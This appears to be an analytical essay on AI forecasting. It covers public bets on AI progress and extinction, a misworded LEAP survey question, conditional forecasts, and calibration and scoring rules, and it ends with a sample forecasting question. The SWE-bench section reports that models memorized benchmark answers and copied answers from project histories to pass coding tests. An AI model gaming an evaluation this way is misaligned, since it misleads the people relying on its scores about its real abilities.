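Barnett took the other side in his next bet. In *AI Bet!* (January 2023), the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labor economics midterm. Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promises. He bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan would do the grading, but Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok if a question or a grade seemed unfair.

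Two months later, Caplan reported that GPT-4 had earned an A on the same midterm. The bet covered six exams, so this result didn't formally settle it, but it left him little chance of winning. His 95% might still be about right for new technologies in general, since it allows for one failure in 20, but he relied on it too heavily for a technology that was already improving quickly. A commenter made this point when Caplan announced the bet, writing that someone who always follows such averages will usually be right but will miss every technology that succeeds.

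### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction couldn't collect after winning, so Caplan pays the pessimist in advance. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes two such bets, one with Yudkowsky in 2017 and one with Greg Colbourn in 2026. Caplan gave Colbourn $250. If humans are still alive on January 1, 2030, Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation.

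Ignoring interest, Colbourn gains $250 if the world ends and loses $250 if it doesn't, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction in under four years. The bet is also a loan at an interest rate of at least 19% a year after inflation, so even a very frightened person should prefer a bank loan at a lower rate. But Colbourn has another motive, because when discussing a separate €10,000 bet on extinction with Grilo, he said its value as a signal was important to him.

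Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as evidence that such people don't believe their own forecasts. His argument works only against people who are nearly certain of an early disaster. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction by 2030 still sees an 80% chance that they will have to repay the loan. They may also care more about preventing the disaster than about spending money before it.

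In another bet, Caplan tried to cover both very good and very bad outcomes. His opponent, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity Open Philanthropy and expects AI to transform the world economy but isn't sure in which direction. Under the terms given in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 17%. For world output to quadruple in 20 years, it would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year.

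Caplan will judge the result himself, so Karnofsky has to trust him for 20 years. Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes. If Karnofsky wins because output has halved, Caplan might be unable to pay. Because the bet depends so much on trust, it is better evidence that both men are sincere than that either would insist on being paid.

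### Why people refuse

When Barnett reviewed his 2022 offer, a commenter was surprised that so few people had accepted such favorable terms and wondered whether those who hadn't accepted really believed what they said. Barnett thought most of them hadn't noticed how easy the benchmarks were. Others had said at the time that money would be worth little to them if they were right. Helm-Burger's bet also offered a return of only 33% over nearly eight years, less than stocks have usually returned, so it would have been a poor use of any money he had to set aside for it.

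People with little money have a further reason to refuse a bet. Suppose that losing half one's savings hurts as much as doubling them helps. Someone with $20,000 would then need a 63% chance of winning to accept a $10,000 bet at even odds, while someone with $1 million would need just over 50%. A graduate student and a wealthy investor with the same beliefs could therefore respond differently to the same offer, and the student's refusal wouldn't be a sign of bluffing.

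Some people refuse bets because they object to gambling on principle or because their employers would object. Others reasonably suspect that anyone eager to bet has studied the terms more closely than they have. A refusal is more informative when it comes with a counter-offer, as when Alexander proposed 2036 rather than just rejecting 2029. Critics who suspect someone of bluffing can ask which date and odds that person would accept.

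## Why measurable forecasts are hard to write and easy to misread

Bettors read the terms closely because one of them will have to pay. Most forecasts have no opponent checking the wording, and even careful researchers have published the figure for one question as the answer to another.

### A forecast about the panel, reported as a forecast about AI

In one of LEAP's first surveys, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote in the report described a third question: how likely the panel was to choose "rapid".

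The three questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert gives the panel a 90% chance of recognizing it, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance of wrongly choosing "rapid" anyway. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The question that panelists actually saw is even harder, because it asks what share of people would choose "rapid". An expert might expect that share to be large in one future and small in the other, and the best single answer then depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, the best answer is 35% if the institute squares the errors, which it did, and 20% if it doesn't.

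Few panelists can have worked this out. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", but nobody can now tell which question the experts were answering.

The institute had a good reason for its wording, since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. It said the mistake didn't affect its main findings, and titotal agreed that one faulty question doesn't invalidate the rest. The best remedy is to ask each expert for their own probability and, separately, for a forecast of the panel's verdict, and to score only that forecast. LEAP's AGI forecast also depends on the panel's later verdict, but someone who trusts the panel would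 give nearly the same year for AGI itself, so the wording does less harm.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also pointed out that even the slow scenario had robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, so people who expected less progress than that had no answer to choose. A fourth option, "slower than any of these", would have solved the problem.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

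A clearly worded forecast can still leave an assumption unstated. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project specified that its dates assume AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". Before then, its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for government slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed they did not.

The choice can change a forecast a lot. Assuming no slowdown, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Suppose someone agrees with him, but also sees a 25% chance of a government slowdown that would cut the probability to 20%. Their overall forecast is

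0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Readers who saw only the 60% and the 50% would think the two people disagreed about the technology.

Halstead's 60% is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming another. It can be scored only if the condition holds, so the condition needs resolution criteria too. "As fast as is technically feasible" is a poor condition because it never quite holds. If a company spends two extra months on safety tests, people can argue about whether the forecast still counts. "No US law limits the computing power used to train AI" is much easier to check. Forecasters should also publish an unconditional probability, because they can't avoid being scored on it by arguing about the condition.

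Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts for another reason. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any policy would change that chance. They would learn more from forecasts of the same event under different policies.

Forecasts that depend on whether a policy is adopted are easy to misread. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a law restricting AI has a 60% chance of passing if progress is fast but only 10% if it is slow. The law cuts the chance of some milestone by 2030 from 70% to 50% if progress is fast, and from 10% to 5% if it is slow. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would give the milestone a 44% chance if the law passes and a 28% chance if it doesn't. A reader could conclude that the law makes the milestone more likely, when it makes it less likely in both cases. The first forecast is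 higher only because the law is more likely to pass when progress is fast. Anyone who wants to know the law's effect has to ask forecasters to estimate it directly.

Questions can also fail because the source meant to settle them disappears. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were at persuading people, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so the question never resolved, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* A careful question writer names a second source in advance and states when the question becomes void.

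### How a leading coding test lost its value

Benchmarks avoid most of these problems because a computer produces the score. But the score is only a proxy for the ability people care about, and SWE-bench Verified shows that a proxy can fail in many ways.

The test consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets a description of each problem and the code from before the problem was fixed. It writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

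Many of the problems were faulty despite that checking. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

An estimated 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. An AI that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 84%. The median AI Digest forecaster had predicted a best score of 88% for the end of 2025, but the actual best was 80.9%. Some forecasters may have been right about AI but wrong about the test. Epoch AI doubted this, because other analyses had put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

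However, some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the projects' code is public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. This weakens Epoch AI's argument, because a model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the expected answer. Since memorized answers raise a score that faulty tests lower, it is hard to tell whether 80.9% was too low or too high.

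AI can also pass sound tests with work that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each AI system's approval rate by 68%. Even then, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

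METR doesn't conclude that AI was incapable of acceptable work. The models, the newest from late 2025, had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after comments. The correction is also rough. It rests on only 47 human fixes, so chance could have moved the 68% by about 13 points in either direction. But it would still have been badly wrong to read a 60% score as "AI can handle 60% of these problems".

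OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026, less than six months after making the recommendation, OpenAI had withdrawn it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even a model that solved all the sound tasks would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%, which was possible because some of them had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

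The way people run a test also affects the scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models take SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore has to specify the test set-up.

These faults affect judgments about forecasters as well as about AI. The month OpenAI abandoned the test, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed it as an area where progress had been surprisingly slow compared with AI 2027.

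### Easy to measure or worth measuring

Automatic tests of code take little effort to run and produce the same result every time. Maintainers' reviews are closer to measuring what matters, but they take more work and vary from person to person. That variation is probably why METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the fixes that real projects had accepted. Even more important questions, such as whether companies still need programmers, may take years to answer, and people may still disagree about the reasons for the outcome.

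Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give an extreme example. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number. But the question's rules defined parity as success on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and the two didn't think such exams could even show whether AI would replace workers. A headline about the 96% would have led readers to think the forecasters had claimed much more than they had.

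The best remedy is to have a computer grade thousands of tasks while experts review a random sample of the same work. If the two results diverge, the benchmark has stopped measuring what people wanted it to. Unpublished problems also help, since models can't have memorized the answers. Forecasters can guard against saturation by predicting when a score will reach a given level, because a question about the score in 2030 is useless if every model is near 100% by 2028.

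### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can misjudge their own uncertainty even when the question is sound. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of contestants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest.

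Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, judged readers' forecast ranges before the answers were known by counting how many ranges contained each possible result. On the programming question, no result fell within more than half of the ranges. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong whatever happens by 2027, even though each claimed to be 90% sure and could have guaranteed being right by answering "0% to 100%".

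Suppose five people answer "40% to 60%" and five others answer "80% to 95%". A result of 50% is inside five ranges, 90% is inside the other five, and 70% is inside none. Either group might turn out to be right, but the ten people can't all be as reliable as they say.

Carlini found overconfidence on every question, which is stronger evidence of poor calibration than a bad result on one, since a well-calibrated group may misjudge a single topic together. He saw it both in people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who expected language models to be useless. The AI Digest participants did better with their one-year ranges, at least on benchmarks. Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead, which requires much wider ranges.

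One remedy is a scoring rule that makes narrow ranges costly when they miss. For a 90% range, a standard rule is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

If the result is 95%, someone who answered "60% to 80%" gets a penalty of 20 + 20 × 15 = 320, while someone who answered "30% to 99%" gets only 69. Raising the top of a range by one point always adds 1 to the penalty, but it also removes 20 if the result is above the new top. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as there is more than a 5% chance that the result will be above the range. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom, so forecasters do best by giving an honest 90% range.

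### Bold dates and their effects

Scoring rules work only on people who agree to be scored. In public debate, a prediction that AGI will arrive soon gets attention at once, and by the time it fails most people have forgotten it. The State of AI Report observes that most AI commentary about the year ahead is never checked. Selective quotation makes this worse. If fifty forecasters give honest estimates spread around 2035 and reporters quote the earliest, the public hears a date that hardly any of the fifty believe. Reporters could help by printing a forecaster's previous dates next to the new one, and forecasters can do this themselves, as the AI Futures Project does.

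Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. A warning that AGI is near could speed its arrival by persuading investors to fund bigger data centers, or delay it by persuading governments to intervene.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus accuses people who warned of imminent AGI of speeding up the race they wanted to slow. He thinks their warnings gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich, and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suggests this may partly explain why Pentagon head Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human control. Marcus also fears that people will ignore the warnings when AGI really is close.

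The warnings plausibly had some such effect, but Marcus doesn't try to measure it. Investors also had the companies' fast-growing revenue to consider, and company leaders were promising AGI themselves. To separate these influences, someone would have to find out which forecasts investors and officials had read before making their decisions.

People who publish these forecasts think warnings help society avoid the outcomes they describe. Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that much of the forecasts' value to policymakers comes from identifying what might lead to a catastrophe and which scenarios to avoid. The AI Futures Project followed its scenario with a plan for a better outcome, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Growing public and government attention to AI led some concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study to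 lower their estimates of the risk, which is slight evidence that warnings can work. Nobody knows whether warnings have sped up AI progress more than they have slowed it.

A warning that leads people to reduce a risk will look wrong afterward. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if nobody hears about it, and governments cut the risk by five percentage points for every ten points in the published forecast. Publishing 20% reduces the risk to 10%, so the forecast is twice the actual risk. Only a forecast of about 13% would still be accurate after publication, but it would prevent less. Someone who cares mainly about prevention might be tempted to publish 30%. Forecasters can stay honest by publishing two labeled estimates, one of the risk if nobody responds and one of the risk they actually expect.

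### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a well-tested theory or a good track record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI has never wiped out a species, and no accepted theory predicts how likely it is to do so.

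Without such evidence, the estimates vary widely. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero.

A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate about rare events. If the true chance of something is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, their expected Brier score gets worse by only about 0.0001 (0.01²), too little to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take about a trillion forecasts to distinguish, by Brier score, a perfect forecaster from one who is identical except for never going below 1%. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would raise these groups' estimates of AI risk.

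They object only to this use of forecasting. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can help governments, because those events happen often enough for people to learn who forecasts well. Their objection therefore does not apply to most forecasts about the next five to ten years.

Hickman replies that nobody can make policy without assuming something about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range of risks they have in mind. A commenter on their essay added that, because the risk is uncertain, a good policy should also work if it is high.

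Hickman also thinks that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on February 24. The example favors probabilities over vague words, but forecasters had many past invasions to learn from, so it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction.

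How much the unreliability matters depends on what a policy costs. Ignoring other effects, a policy is worth its cost if the risk is above

break-even risk = cost of the policy / (share of the risk it removes × loss if the disaster happens)

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output, and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $10 billion, it breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, so the median expert and the median superforecaster would both support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If it costs $1 trillion, it breaks even at a risk of 10%, so both would oppose it, but the most worried quarter of experts would support it.

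Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against very expensive policies, because support for those policies depends on estimates that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, and argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But opponents of the $1 trillion policy also rely on a forecast that the risk is below 10%. If someone treats extinction as an unlimited loss, the formula justifies any policy at any probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

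Governments can also prepare without agreeing on a probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners develop responses to a crisis over Taiwan while still disagreeing about how likely one is. This works for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, but a government choosing between a $1 trillion policy and doing nothing still has to decide whether it thinks the probability is above or below 10%.

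### A sample question

The question below is about whether AI can write software fixes that people would use. Maintainers judge the fixes, because automatic tests have proved too easy to pass with poor work. The problems are new, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. With 1,000 problems, chance should move the result by less than three percentage points either way. If each review takes half an hour and costs $50, two reviews per fix would cost about $100,000, so someone would have to fund the test before forecasters began.

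> **Will maintainers accept at least 75% of AI-written software fixes in a test held in late 2028?** In October 2028, the organizer will randomly draw 1,000 problems reported between July 1 and September 30, 2028, in the 40 open-source projects listed with this question, and will choose one AI system that is on public sale on October 1. The system may spend up to $50 on each problem and revise each fix once after comments. Two maintainers will review each final fix, mixed in with human contributions, without being told who wrote it, and a third will settle any disagreement. The answer is yes if maintainers accept at least 75% of the fixes they have judged by December 31, 2028, and no if they accept fewer. The question is void if they have judged fewer than 500 by then. Forecasters will give (1) their probability that the answer is yes; (2) their probability that the answer is yes if no US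 federal law limiting the computing power used to train AI takes effect before October 1, 2028 (void if one does); (3) the percentages of accepted fixes that they think the result has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding; and (4) their probability, which nobody will score, that by the end of 2028 most large software companies will let AI change their products without a person reviewing the code.
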